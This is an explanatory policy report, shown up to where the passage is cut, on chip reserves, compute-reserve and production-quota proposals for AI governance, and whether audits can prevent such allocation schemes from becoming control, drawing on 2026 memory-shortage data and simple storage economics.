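# International reserves and shared allocation of scarce chips, and whether audits can keep them from becoming control

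## The chip shortage and the meaning of reserve, allocation, audit and control

An international chip reserve would be a stock of computer chips, or a contracted right to chips not yet made, that several countries hold for release in a shortage. Under shared allocation, countries or companies agree on a rule for dividing scarce chips instead of leaving the division to price alone. No international chip reserve appears to be in operation as of December 2026, but governments and researchers have proposed stockpiling chips, sharing them out or limiting their flow, because memory chips and the processors that run artificial intelligence (AI) are both scarce. A body that can hand out chips in a shortage can also withhold them, so those who depend on it may have to do what it wants. Independent audits are one possible restraint on that power, and the main question about all such schemes is how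 much audits can limit it.

### Memory chips, AI accelerators and the wafers they share

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of almost all computers, phones, cars and servers. It holds the data a processor is using, while NAND flash chips keep files when the power is off. An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip package, such as Nvidia's, that does the calculations for training and running AI models. Those calculations need data faster than ordinary DRAM can deliver it, so accelerators contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of DRAM chips stacked, connected together and placed beside the processor. The connection is 16 times as wide as an ordinary memory channel, according to the William Blair analyst Sebastien Naji, and HBM4, the newest generation, doubles its width to 2,048 bits. Manufacturers cannot finish an accelerator without HBM, so a shortage of HBM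 also limits the supply of accelerators.

HBM and ordinary DRAM are both made on silicon wafers, the thin discs on which factories print chips, but HBM needs many more of them per bit. Micron, an American memory maker, said in its *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) that HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to yield the same number of bits on the same manufacturing process. HBM3E is the generation before HBM4, and DDR5 is the current ordinary DRAM. Micron expected a higher ratio for HBM4 because of its greater performance and more complex packaging. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) repeated the three-to-one ratio and added that it rises with each generation. By June 2026 a Micron executive was speaking of "more than three times", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Micron profits from scarcity, so its numbers call for some care,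 but it first gave this one in 2024, well before the steepest price rises.

Moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM leaves less memory for other buyers. If a factory moves a share *s* of its wafers, and HBM needs *r* times as many wafers per bit, the factory's total output in bits falls to 1 − *s* + *s*/*r* of what it was. With *r* = 3 and an illustrative *s* of 30 percent, the factory makes 30 percent less ordinary memory and 20 percent less memory overall.

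Manufacturers can switch later wafers from HBM back to ordinary memory. According to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce found in mid-2026 that ordinary server modules had become more profitable than HBM, and that makers could threaten to switch capacity back if HBM buyers refused their prices. Such a switch would help phone and car makers less than it might seem, because the buyers of server modules are largely the same data-centre companies that buy HBM.

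### The shortage at the end of 2026

Three companies make nearly all the world's DRAM: Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea, and Micron. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts their share of production above 90 percent in *AI Has a Memory Problem* and at 95 percent in *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Their share of revenue is slightly lower. It was 87.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 37.8 percent, SK hynix at 28.7 and Micron at 20.6, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Smaller makers such as Nanya grew faster that quarter by selling older types of memory that the big three are moving away from.

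Data centres will consume 50 to 70 percent of all memory chips made in 2026, according to estimates that CSIS collected. In August, TrendForce forecast in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that DRAM and NAND would take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

The contract price of one common chip, a 16-gigabit DDR5, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The same article cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369 percent from a year earlier to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter. The volume of memory shipped grew by only about 4 percent, so almost all of the increase came from higher prices. Phone and PC shipments fell by about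 20 percent.

The wafers used for HBM explain only part of this. Cloud companies have also been buying ordinary server memory in bulk, and Evertiq reports that TrendForce named their additional orders as the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. Manufacturers also cut output of conventional DRAM from 2024 to avoid a glut, according to Alex He's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*. In June of that year, Micron told investors that it would finish its fiscal year with wafer capacity a low double-digit percentage below its 2022 peak. In IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), the market analyst Soo Kyoum Kim goes further, writing that supply "is being managed" and that producers are letting prices reflect scarcity instead of racing to fill every wafer. In December 2025, by contrast, Micron said it was maximising output from its existing plants and still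 falling short in every market segment. Both accounts may be right, because a company can run its plants at full capacity in 2026 and still fall short if it chose not to build more of them earlier.

New factories are slow to relieve a shortage. One costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start production, according to CSIS. Planned dates also change. In June 2024, Micron expected its New York site to add no supply before fiscal 2028. By December 2025, it expected supply from the site "in 2030 and beyond", though it had moved its first new Idaho factory forward to mid-2027. When Micron raised its construction budget again in September 2026, most of the extra money was for clean-room space that would open in late 2028 or after, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*.

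Forecasts of when supply will catch up differ by years, roughly according to who gains from them. Memory makers warn of a shortage until 2029 or 2030, while TrendForce expects prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. In TrendForce's pessimistic case for sellers, the fall begins in the last quarter of 2027. Jeff Pu of GF Securities expects contract prices to fall from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM*. The head of Acer, which buys memory for its computers, has accused memory makers of hyping the shortage to protect their margins.

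None of these dates is very reliable. In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised the firm's forecast of the 2027 memory market from $842.7 billion to more than $1.28 trillion. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026), the firm lowered its 2027 forecasts for DRAM and NAND on 25 November, but the lowered figures still add up to about $1.57 trillion. Prices that level off at several times what buyers paid in 2025 would not mean the shortage had ended.

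By late 2026 price pressure was easing slightly. TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM contract prices to rise 10–15 percent in the fourth quarter, more slowly than before, partly because long-term contracts capped prices on nearly half of the volume buyers were purchasing. For 2027 it forecast rises of 5–10 percent in the first quarter, shrinking to between zero and 5 percent by the third, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The autumn fall in AI companies' share prices had little visible effect on memory orders. In a late-November note, TrendForce said DRAM purchasing had slowed a little, but it attributed this to the US midterm elections, possible changes in how Nvidia finances smaller cloud companies, and restrictions on the flow of advanced chips, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*.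 Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders for server memory, and North American ones took most of what they gave up.

### Four tools for a shortage

The simplest tool is a stock of chips in a warehouse, which the owner releases when supply fails. Companies routinely keep small stocks, and Micron reported 126 days of inventory in December 2025. A buffer stock is one whose manager buys when prices are low and sells when they are high, to steady the price. Storing chips for years is harder than storing metal because chips become outdated. Micron began shipping HBM3E in volume in 2024 and was shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's next platform by March 2026, so within two years a stock of HBM3E would have become much less useful to companies building new accelerators.

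A contracted right to capacity is a claim on future output, so the holder does not need to store chips, and the chips are new when they arrive. Private companies already buy such rights on a large scale. Micron has signed 16 agreements with customers ranging from four of the largest cloud companies to nine smaller automotive suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). The agreements run for five years, through 2030, on take-or-pay terms, meaning the customer pays for the agreed volume whether or not it takes delivery, and each has a price floor and ceiling. Customers have put up $18 billion in cash and $4 billion in letters of credit as guarantees. The contracts are worth at least $100 billion to Micron, according to S&P Global (2026), and General Motors holds one of them, according to S&P Global's automotive service. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly made agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a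 month, which CSIS equates to roughly 40 percent of world output. A country or group of countries could buy similar rights, but would be in line behind customers that have already paid deposits.

Under an agreement to share in an emergency, each member keeps its own chips or contracts in normal times and promises to give up part of them when an agreed trigger occurs, much as fire brigades in neighbouring towns promise to answer each other's calls. The arrangement depends on who may declare the emergency, and on whether a member keeps its promise when its own factories are short of chips.

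A standing allocation divides the supply at all times, not only during shortages, as an irrigation district divides a river among farms every season. Memory makers already do this privately. Micron, for example, had allocated all of its 2026 HBM output to customers before the end of 2025. A public scheme would give such decisions to an allocator, the body that runs a reserve or decides who gets what. Despite its name, the proposed compute reserve is a standing allocation, because it is a public body that would buy most leading AI chips and decide how fast to release them.

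### The two audits

An allocation audit is an independent check of whether a scheme followed its rule. If a food bank gives parcels to families below a certain income, for example, an inspector could visit the families to see whether they ate the food or sold it. The inspector could also check the food bank's records to see whether the manager followed the income rule or favored friends.

The visit to the families corresponds to an audit of recipients, the countries or companies that receive chips under a scheme. Inspectors check that the chips are where the recipient said they would be and are used for the work it declared. Diversion means that chips have gone to another user or use. The inspection of the books corresponds to an audit of the allocator. Inspectors check whether it held the stock it reported, released chips when the rule required it, and treated similar applicants alike.

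Audits of recipients and audits of the allocator protect different parties. An allocator that audits recipients learns where their chips are and how they use them, and if nobody audits the allocator, this knowledge adds to its power. Auditing the allocator helps protect recipients, but it can only show whether the allocator followed its rules. If those rules require it to favour its political friends, it can do so and still pass the audit.

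### Four signs of control

Control here means power over recipients beyond what is needed to get them through a shortage. Four signs of it serve as a working test, which has no legal standing.

- Access depends on conduct unrelated to the shortage. A landlord with one working boiler heats only the flats of tenants who have dropped their complaints about the rent.
- The scheme is the main or only route to supply. An island has a single pharmacy, and a customer who falls out with the pharmacist has nowhere else to go.
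- The scheme outlasts the shortage. A council brings in parking permits while builders occupy half the street, and still demands them years after the builders have left.
- Nobody can check or appeal its decisions. A school with too few places picks its pupils behind closed doors and gives rejected families no reasons.

The signs come in degrees, and one alone may mean little. The island pharmacist, for example, may be fair. If a scheme shows all four signs, its recipients must please whoever runs it and cannot leave it, wait for it to end or contest what it does.

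Three companies sell most of the world's DRAM, and they already decide privately who gets it. According to CSIS, nine American industry associations have asked the US government to ensure that consumer-facing firms get a share of existing capacity, while the makers reply that intervention could "distort" the market. A public scheme might therefore reduce the sellers' power over chip buyers while giving whoever runs the scheme power over them too.

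Some proposals are openly designed for control. A compute reserve that holds most leading chips to set the pace of their release would show the second sign, and its supporters defend that power as the purpose of the scheme. The four signs describe what a scheme does to its recipients and don't settle whether the result is worth having.

### The kinds of evidence

There is no international chip reserve to observe, so the evidence has to come from similar cases. Written proposals set out a scheme's intended rules, which have not been tested in a crisis. Economic models can show when storage or rationing helps, given assumptions about prices and behaviour that may not hold in a real shortage. Past schemes for oil, tin, nuclear fuel and vaccines did face real crises, though these goods differ from chips in how they age and how many producers exist. The memory-chip trade has also been coordinated,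 often to manage prices or trade disputes rather than to share out supply. Governments today direct chips through orders and export licences, but mostly alone and in their own interests.

Technical tests can show whether a method for locating or counting chips works on the equipment tested, but not whether a powerful country would admit inspectors. Field experiments come closest to measuring what an audit changes, because they compare people who expect one with people who do not. However, their subjects do not run chip reserves, and few of them could refuse an audit.

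## Proposals for chip stockpiles, compute reserves and production limits

American writers worried about losing access to chips from Asia have proposed stockpiling chips for release in an emergency. Researchers worried about the speed of AI development have proposed buying up AI accelerators and keeping some in reserve, or capping their production, so that fewer reach the companies that want them.

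Readers can judge whether a scheme has been thought through by checking if the written proposal says who buys the chips, who holds them, what triggers their release, who decides and who pays. Gaps matter because officials would have to fill them in the middle of a crisis. Even a complete proposal cannot show whether a government would keep funding the scheme or follow its rules. Congress set up a stockpile of protective and medical equipment to prepare the United States for pandemics, but officials barely replenished it as other priorities came up, according to Ford's chapter in the Hoover Institution's book *Silicon Triangle*, *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers*.

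### Stockpiles as insurance

The simplest proposal is for the government to buy and store chips. Jeffrey Nadaner, a former Pentagon official, and Alexander Gray, a former chief of staff of the National Security Council, argued for this in The National Interest's *Taking Stock of Semiconductors*, after the 2021 chip shortage had nearly shut down many American car plants. Both worked for SAFE Commanding Heights, a group concerned with industrial supply chains. They cited a Commerce Department survey in which manufacturers had only five days' supply of the chips their production lines needed, down from about forty days three years earlier.

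Under Nadaner and Gray's plan, the federal government would use bulk purchases, tax incentives or other policies to set aside up to a month's worth of the most commonly used chips. The Defense Department would hold the stock because of its skill in large-scale logistics, though they admit that the department has managed its critical minerals stockpile poorly. Taxpayers would presumably pay, since the stock would have to stay full regardless of market or budget conditions. Civilian companies could draw on it, unlike the department's other reserves.

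The plan barely covers how the stock would be released. Nadaner and Gray want it to relieve "supply shocks", but they do not define a shock or name the official who would declare one. They also do not say which companies would get chips first, although a month's supply would soon need dividing. They hope that a known reserve would make the Chinese government less confident of coercing the United States by cutting off Asian chips. That might work for a short blockade, but a month's supply would help little in a long one, because new factories take years to build.

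Ford thinks a government-only stockpile would probably fail. Oil keeps for a long time and is not very specialised, whereas Texas Instruments alone makes as many as 18,000 types of chip, and the industry has 200,000 to 300,000 product lines in production at any time. He is unsure whether stocking even the fifty most common types would be useful, and the most advanced processors lose value as they age. Memory suits a stockpile better, because several makers build it to common standards and buyers can switch between them. Ford points out that this also makes a complete loss of memory supply less likely. In 2026, however, the three big makers are all short at once, so switching does not help.

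Ford would leave ordinary mismatches of supply and demand to business, and keep public money for insuring against the loss of an Asian partner's chips through war, blockade or natural disaster. By that standard, the memory shortage of 2026 would probably not justify a public reserve.

For more serious cases, he would spread the stock among chip users. When the Defense Department buys a weapon, it would also buy enough chips for the weapon's whole service life. Companies in sectors such as cars, aerospace and electronics would get a tax credit of perhaps 25 percent on chip inventories above 45 days' supply. The Hoover Institution's executive summary of the book recommends similar measures.

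A carmaker that uses $1 million worth of chips a day and holds 75 days' supply would receive a credit of $7.5 million if the credit applied only to the 30 extra days. The carmaker would own the chips and decide when to use them, without needing an official's approval. The credit would have to start well before a shortage, though. Ford notes that Huawei and other Chinese firms made the last shortage worse by stockpiling ahead of expected US sanctions, and a credit introduced during a shortage would pay every company to stockpile too.

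Ford also describes a chip exchange that others have suggested, and says it needs more study. A private operator would buy and sell common chips in normal times, and would earn its income from management fees or price differences. The US government would own the inventory, worth a few hundred million dollars, until the operator sold it. In a severe crisis the whole inventory would go to government needs such as defence and critical infrastructure, so a phone maker that had used the exchange for years would lose access when it most needed chips. The exchange would also be tiny compared with today's market, since $300 million is about three hours of the world's DRAM sales at the prices of the third quarter of 2026.

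Ford wants the government to write a rationing plan before a crisis, regardless of what stock exists. He would put defence first and then civilian needs such as critical infrastructure, emergency health care and aviation safety. A company that received no chips could at least compare the decision with the plan, which it could not do under Nadaner and Gray's scheme.

In *Beyond the CHIPS Act*, published in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, former Defense Department aide Alexander Sarti is sceptical of a national chip reserve for industries such as defence, telecommunications, aviation and finance, to be released if China blockaded or invaded Taiwan. He expects chips to become obsolete within three to five years, and doubts that a federal government that is cutting its own staff and capacity could run such a programme or have it ready in time. He also argues that a reserve would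 only delay the damage, and would rather spend the money on new ways of making chips. His point about delay is weaker than the others, because emergency stocks are meant to buy time, for example by keeping telephone networks running through a three-month blockade.

### What governments were planning in 2026

Governments have mostly responded to the memory shortage with plans to make more chips. *From K-Semiconductor to AI superpower* (Lin, 2026) reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, announced a programme in late June that aims to double the country's DRAM output within five years. The United States is working through Pax Silica, a group of allied countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. The group had 14 members, including Japan, South Korea and India, when the US official Jacob Helberg described its plans to Nikkei Asia in May. VietTimes' *Mỹ thúc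 đẩy liên minh Pax Silica*, which summarises the interview, reports that Washington wants joint projects with its allies, above all with Samsung and SK hynix, and is considering memory production at an industrial site of more than 1,600 hectares in the Philippines. Helberg's reported plans include neither a shared stock nor a rule for dividing chips among members. The Japanese, South Korean and Indian governments have not prominently proposed chip reserves of their own.

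However, the United States is planning to stockpile some of the materials used in chips. Evertiq's *US plans USD 12 billion critical minerals stockpile* (2026) describes a fund that combines a $10 billion loan from the government's Export-Import Bank with $2 billion of private money. The fund would buy and store lithium, nickel, rare earths and other minerals to keep American industry running for a time if supplies failed. Evertiq expects the federal loan to come with rules that could give the government a more direct say in how the reserve is managed. A publicly funded chip reserve would probably come with similar conditions.

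In July a trade group that includes Samsung, SK hynix and Micron lobbied against US government action on domestic memory supply. The group said such action would make matters worse and suggested tax deductions on consumer electronics instead (Morales, 2026, *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention*). A deduction would help households afford more expensive laptops, but it would not increase the supply of chips. Because output is nearly fixed in the short run, much of the money could go to memory makers through higher prices.

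### A compute reserve to set the pace of AI

The proposed compute reserve has a different aim. It appeals to people who want to be able to slow AI down, because chips are easier to count and withhold than data or algorithms. The proposal comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 19 researchers at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. The paper presents the reserve as an option rather than a recommendation, and the researchers say they disagree about which of the paper's policies, if any, would be desirable.

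A government, or several together, would first buy most or all of the most advanced AI chips from the leading makers, paying the market price to preserve the makers' incentive to build factories. The US might be able to do this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government have its orders filled first. The reserve would then resell the chips or rent out computing time on them, and set the pace of AI development by deciding how many to release. It could refuse large sales or rentals to customers it had not vetted. Chips not yet released could earn money from uses such as graphics rendering or lower-risk AI projects, though someone would have to check that they were not used for anything else.

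Sastry and colleagues suggest that the reserve might review the evidence every six months and decide how many chips to let through. In their example, the reserve finds that AI is advancing somewhat too fast for society to adapt, so it fills half of each order from the previous six months. A company that had ordered 100,000 chips would get 50,000. The reserve would buy the other 50,000 and keep them for at least six more months. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that one order would cost the reserve $1.5 billion.

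If the company ordered 100,000 chips every half-year and the reserve kept filling half the order, the company and the reserve would each have 200,000 chips after four reviews. Releasing the reserve's stock all at once would then double what the company had received in two years, causing the kind of jump the reserve was set up to prevent. The longer the reserve held chips back, the more carefully it would have to release them. Companies would also learn to game the rule. A company that wanted 100,000 chips and expected to get half its order could ask for 200,000, unless it had to put down a deposit.

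The 50 percent cut treats every customer alike, so officials have little chance to favour some over others. They would have much more discretion in vetting customers and in deciding which projects were safe enough to use the chips still in the reserve.

Sastry and colleagues warn that the reserve might give too much power to its member states or to the individual officials who run it. It would need a great deal of public money at the start, and the chips would lose value before they were used. Its purchases would probably push up chip prices, although such a large buyer might be able to negotiate lower ones. The researchers add that societies rarely let policymakers set the speed of a whole technical field, and they leave open whether doing so would ever be wise.

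They do see limits to that power, since the reserve would slow the growth of computing power without taking away chips already in use, and researchers could keep improving algorithms. The paper cites the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil producers' group OPEC and central banks as evidence that such a body is feasible. The petroleum reserve is a poor match, because it does not buy up most of the world's oil, and drivers can fill their tanks without dealing with it. Central banks are closer in the breadth of their influence, and many countries protect them from day-to-day politics. That protection helps against favouritism but makes it harder for outsiders to overrule a bad decision.

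### Caps on production

A government could slow AI more simply by limiting how much AI computing power chipmakers may produce each year. Sastry and colleagues call this a crude quota and list several problems with it. Prices would rise, and buyers who already struggle to pay would suffer most. Chipmakers would invest less in factories, so production might not increase for several years after the quota was lifted. The government would have little say over who got the chips, except that high prices would drive some buyers away.

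They also expect the quota to cut chipmakers' profits and provoke lasting opposition from powerful firms. In theory, a cap could instead raise profits by restricting supply as a cartel does. The researchers think this unlikely because the few firms in the market can already set high prices. But in 2026, memory makers' revenue soared while the volume they shipped barely grew, which casts some doubt on that view. Demand was also surging, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of limited supply, but it suggests that chipmakers might come to accept a cap that applied to all of them.

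*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes worldwide production limits as part of a "pause button" for AI. Chip-producing countries and blocs, such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, would agree on ceilings for high-performance AI chips and divide them among their own manufacturers. Manufacturers would need a licence to produce above a set threshold, and inspectors would compare their production records with what left the factory. Those that cheated could be fined, lose their licence or be cut off from essential equipment and materials. Regulators could adjust the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed.

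The proposal draws on two models that would lead to very different schemes. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances based on how much it expects legitimate users to need. A similar quota for chips would require an estimate of legitimate demand for AI, and someone would have to decide what counted as legitimate. OPEC's members coordinate output with their own economic and strategic interests in mind, so a chip quota modeled on OPEC would be set by the producing countries, and countries that only buy chips would have no say. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a third precedent, the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the government paid farmers to grow less. If governments paid chipmakers to produce less, taxpayers would bear part of the cost. Otherwise, buyers and chipmakers would bear it.

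The same paper also proposes limits on how many chips each foreign buyer may purchase, reflecting "safety, geopolitical, and developmental considerations". The geopolitical criterion means a country could be allowed fewer chips because of its alliances, even if it used its chips carefully.

The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban the largest training runs and have inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Monitoring would start when HBM and processors are made, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop producing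 AI chips.

A council would govern the treaty and pay its regular budget. Its only members at first would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto a decision by the technical body that ran the scheme day to day. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, and South Korea, home of the two largest memory makers, would have no vote unless the council later admitted them.

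Sales of AI chips within and between member countries would have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members would have a presumption of denial. But members would still have to announce each transfer 14 days ahead and wait for the technical body to approve it, and the council's veto covers that body's decisions. Read literally, the draft would let the United States or China stop a shipment from South Korea to Brazil even if South Korea and Brazil had kept every rule.

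The council could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, leaving enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. The aim is to stop a country from stockpiling chips, then quitting the treaty and racing ahead. The article on production gives no rule for dividing the limited output among buyers, so chips would presumably go to the highest bidders.

The treaty would restrict non-members' access to more than AI chips. Members could sell them other advanced chips only with authorisation, and the draft defines "advanced" broadly enough to include phone processors and probably most new DRAM. A country's supply of ordinary memory could therefore depend on whether it joined an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues intend access to chips to be a reason to join, and members could trade these non-AI chips freely with each other.

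They acknowledge that their plan gives up useful AI and the United States' technological lead, could leak secrets through inspections, would hurt industry and financial markets, and opens some paths to authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it did not exist when they wrote.

### The proposals and the four signs of control

The table applies the four signs to the rules as written. A government might run any of these schemes better or worse than the rules describe.

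| Proposal | Access depends on unrelated conduct | Main or only route to supply | Outlasts the shortage | Hard to check or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stockpile | Not stated | No | The stock is permanent, releases are not | Yes, it has no release rule |
| Chip exchange | No, but government needs come first in a crisis | No | Yes, but trading is voluntary | Less so with a rationing plan |
| Compute reserve | Yes, on AI risk and vetting | Yes, by design | Yes, no end date | Partly: it might publish its criteria, but no appeal is described |
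| Simple output quota | No | No, buyers still deal with makers | Yes | No, the limit is a single number |
| Worldwide quotas with buyer limits | Yes, including geopolitics | Yes | Yes | Inspectors check makers and buyers, not the quota-setters |
| Draft treaty | Yes, on membership and AI limits | Yes | Yes, possibly for decades | The US and China can check each other, others have little recourse |

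The stockpile and the exchange show few of the signs of control because the ordinary market continues alongside them. The stockpile's weakness is that it has no rule for when to release chips. The best defence of this omission is that nobody can foresee the next crisis, and that publishing a trigger would let an adversary know how far it could go before chips were released. Officials could keep the trigger secret and still publish the order in which users would receive chips.

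The simple quota gives its operator less power over individual buyers than the compute reserve does, because the operator cannot use it to single anyone out. But it also restricts a hospital's AI project as much as a risky one. Slowing only the dangerous work requires the power to distinguish between projects, which also makes favouritism possible.

Defenders of the compute reserve can argue that it would slow only those who couldn't get chips elsewhere. A reserve that handled a tenth of the supply would slow nobody, so Sastry and colleagues suggest making it the main or sole route to advanced chips, which would also encourage countries to join. Defenders could also argue that the reserve should be permanent, because the risks it is meant to manage would not end when chips became plentiful. Al Ramiah and colleagues could likewise argue that quotas must be worldwide, because a single large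 producer outside the agreement could undo them.

Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their treaty is authoritarian by comparing it with what they expect to happen without it. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. By comparison, a council of two governments watching each other looks like a smaller concentration of power. The argument depends on this forecast, so a reader who doubts that superintelligence is near, or that a few people could keep control of it, has less reason to accept a treaty that gives two governments a veto over everyone else's AI chips.

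The insurance schemes and the limits on AI would also conflict. Al Ramiah and colleagues list "excessive stockpiling" among the grounds for penalizing a buyer and scrutinizing it more closely, and the treaty's production limit exists partly to prevent such stockpiling. A country that stored a year's supply of accelerators in case of a blockade of Taiwan would look to an inspector much like one preparing to break out of the treaty. A reserve of ordinary DRAM for cars, hospitals and telephone networks would raise much less suspicion and be easier to stock.

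## Economic models of storing and rationing chips

Any chip reserve, even one of ordinary DRAM, would cost money in years when nothing went wrong. Economists who study stocks of grain, metals and oil have a simple test for whether the expense is worthwhile. They have also worked out how traders respond to a public stock and how buyers behave in a shortage.

### When storing a chip pays

It pays to store a chip for a year if the chance of a shortage, multiplied by the chip's extra value in a shortage, exceeds the cost of holding it. In symbols, a manager should hold a unit if

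*q* × *m* > *r* + *s* + *a*

Here *q* is the chance of a shortage during the year, and *m* is the extra value a chip has in a shortage, as a multiple of today's price. The other letters are yearly costs per dollar of stock: *r* is interest on the money spent on chips, *s* is storage and insurance, and *a* is ageing, the value a chip loses as newer ones appear.

Whether chips are worth storing depends heavily on their type, as two invented cases show. Suppose memory has a 20 percent chance each year of a shortage that triples its price. A dollar's worth would gain $2 in a shortage, so the expected gain is 40 cents. If a year of holding it costs 8 cents for capital, 2 for storage and 15 for ageing, the total is 25 cents and storing it is worthwhile. Accelerators might face the same chance of a shortage, but with a price rise of only 50 percent, which makes the expected gain 10 cents. If ageing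 costs 30 cents and the other costs are the same, holding them costs 40 cents, so storing them loses money. The yearly chance of a shortage would have to exceed 12.5 percent to justify storing memory and 80 percent to justify storing accelerators.

The actual jump in memory prices was larger. The DDR5 contract price rose enough between October 2025 and September 2026 to make *m* about 4.5. At the same holding cost, buying a stock that October would have made sense even if the chance of such a shortage had looked as low as 6 percent.

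Nobody knew the chance of a disruption in advance, and rare events leave few records to estimate it from. For oil, the Cato Institute's *Good Money After Bad* describes a way to derive that probability from the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on where traders expect the oil price to go. Chips have no comparably deep options market, so the manager of a chip reserve would have to rely more on guesswork.

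### How fast chips age

Large cloud companies write off their accelerators over four to six years, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation. Spread evenly, that is 17 to 25 percent of the purchase price each year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds, using price data from the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of a given amount of computing power on new data-centre chips falls by about 30 percent a year. For chips that do less precise arithmetic, which is enough for many AI tasks, it falls by about 41 percent. When a stored accelerator is released, it therefore has to compete with new chips that provide the same computing power for less money.

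Second-hand prices also show that chips lose value quickly. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a project that runs AI models on discarded hardware, tracked the prices of two older Nvidia accelerators. By March 2026, the A100, released in 2020, had lost 84.2 percent of its launch price, an average of about 27 percent a year. The V100, released in 2018, had lost 99.4 percent, an average of about 48 percent a year, and sold for $60. These annual rates rose as the chips got older. The chips were mostly used, so some of the loss may reflect wear, which a sealed stock would avoid.

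A shortage can interrupt this decline. The price of a one-year rental of the H100, the A100's successor, rose 40 percent from its October 2025 low, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture*. Until late 2025, most observers had expected H100 rents to fall steeply as newer chips arrived, according to the same firm's *The Great GPU Shortage*. Barkr, a company that compiles resale prices for accelerators, found that prices for chips of the same quality rose 18 percent between July 2024 and March 2026.

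This only slightly helps the case for storing accelerators, because the stock would still age in normal years. If ageing stopped in the one year in five with a shortage, the average loss in the invented case would fall from 30 cents to 24. The accelerators would then cost 34 cents to hold, still far more than the expected gain of 10. Some buyers might not want old accelerators at any price. Newer chips do more computing per watt, and Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power can lose money by running old ones.

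The 15 cents for memory is less certain. In Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, the head of the Finnish phone maker Jolla says used memory parts are worth about half as much as new ones, but that discount reflects wear as well as age.

### Finished chips, bare dies, rotating stock and rights to capacity

Finished chips are ready to use as soon as the reserve releases them, but only in products designed for them. Accelerators are an extreme case. The manufacturer joins the HBM and the processor to a shared base through thousands of microscopic connections and seals them into one package. Nobody can practically remove the HBM and use it elsewhere, so a warehouse full of accelerators would not help a company short of HBM. A stock of loose HBM could help an accelerator maker, provided it had matching processors and a packaging line ready.

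A reserve could also hold dies, the bare pieces of silicon that become chips once a factory packages them. Dies cost less than finished chips, and the owner can decide later which package to put them in. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) finds that disruptions cost more when each chip fits only one product, and that designs built from shared parts reduce the cost. That is also a reason to store dies that several products can use. However, if a blockade cut off Asian packaging plants, the dies would be unusable unless there were enough packaging lines elsewhere.

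A reserve's manager can keep the stock current by rotating it, which means regularly selling the oldest chips to ordinary customers and buying new ones. A distributor could replace a reserve equal to three months of its sales four times a year, so the reserve would not fill up with unwanted chips. The manager would still lose money when memory prices fell, and would need customers willing to buy the outgoing chips. Distributors and manufacturers already have such customers, so a government might do better to pay one of them to hold extra stock than to run its own warehouse.

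Rights to production capacity don't age as stored chips do, and they tie up less money. Hindustan Times reports that memory makers now want contracts of up to five years with 25 to 30 percent paid in advance. At 8 percent interest, a 30 percent deposit costs 2.4 cents a year per dollar of chips, compared with 8 cents for chips bought outright. But the holder has to take the chips or resell them, even in years when it doesn't need them.

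A right to future chips is useless if an earthquake stops the factory, and it may be worth little if the seller finds a better customer. W5 Technologies, an Arizona maker of defence communications equipment, had ordered servers months ahead, according to the same article. The supplier told W5 they were on their way, then days later diverted them to a "more important order". Rights are also hard to buy during a shortage. SK hynix, for example, has already sold its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029.

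### Public stocks and private ones

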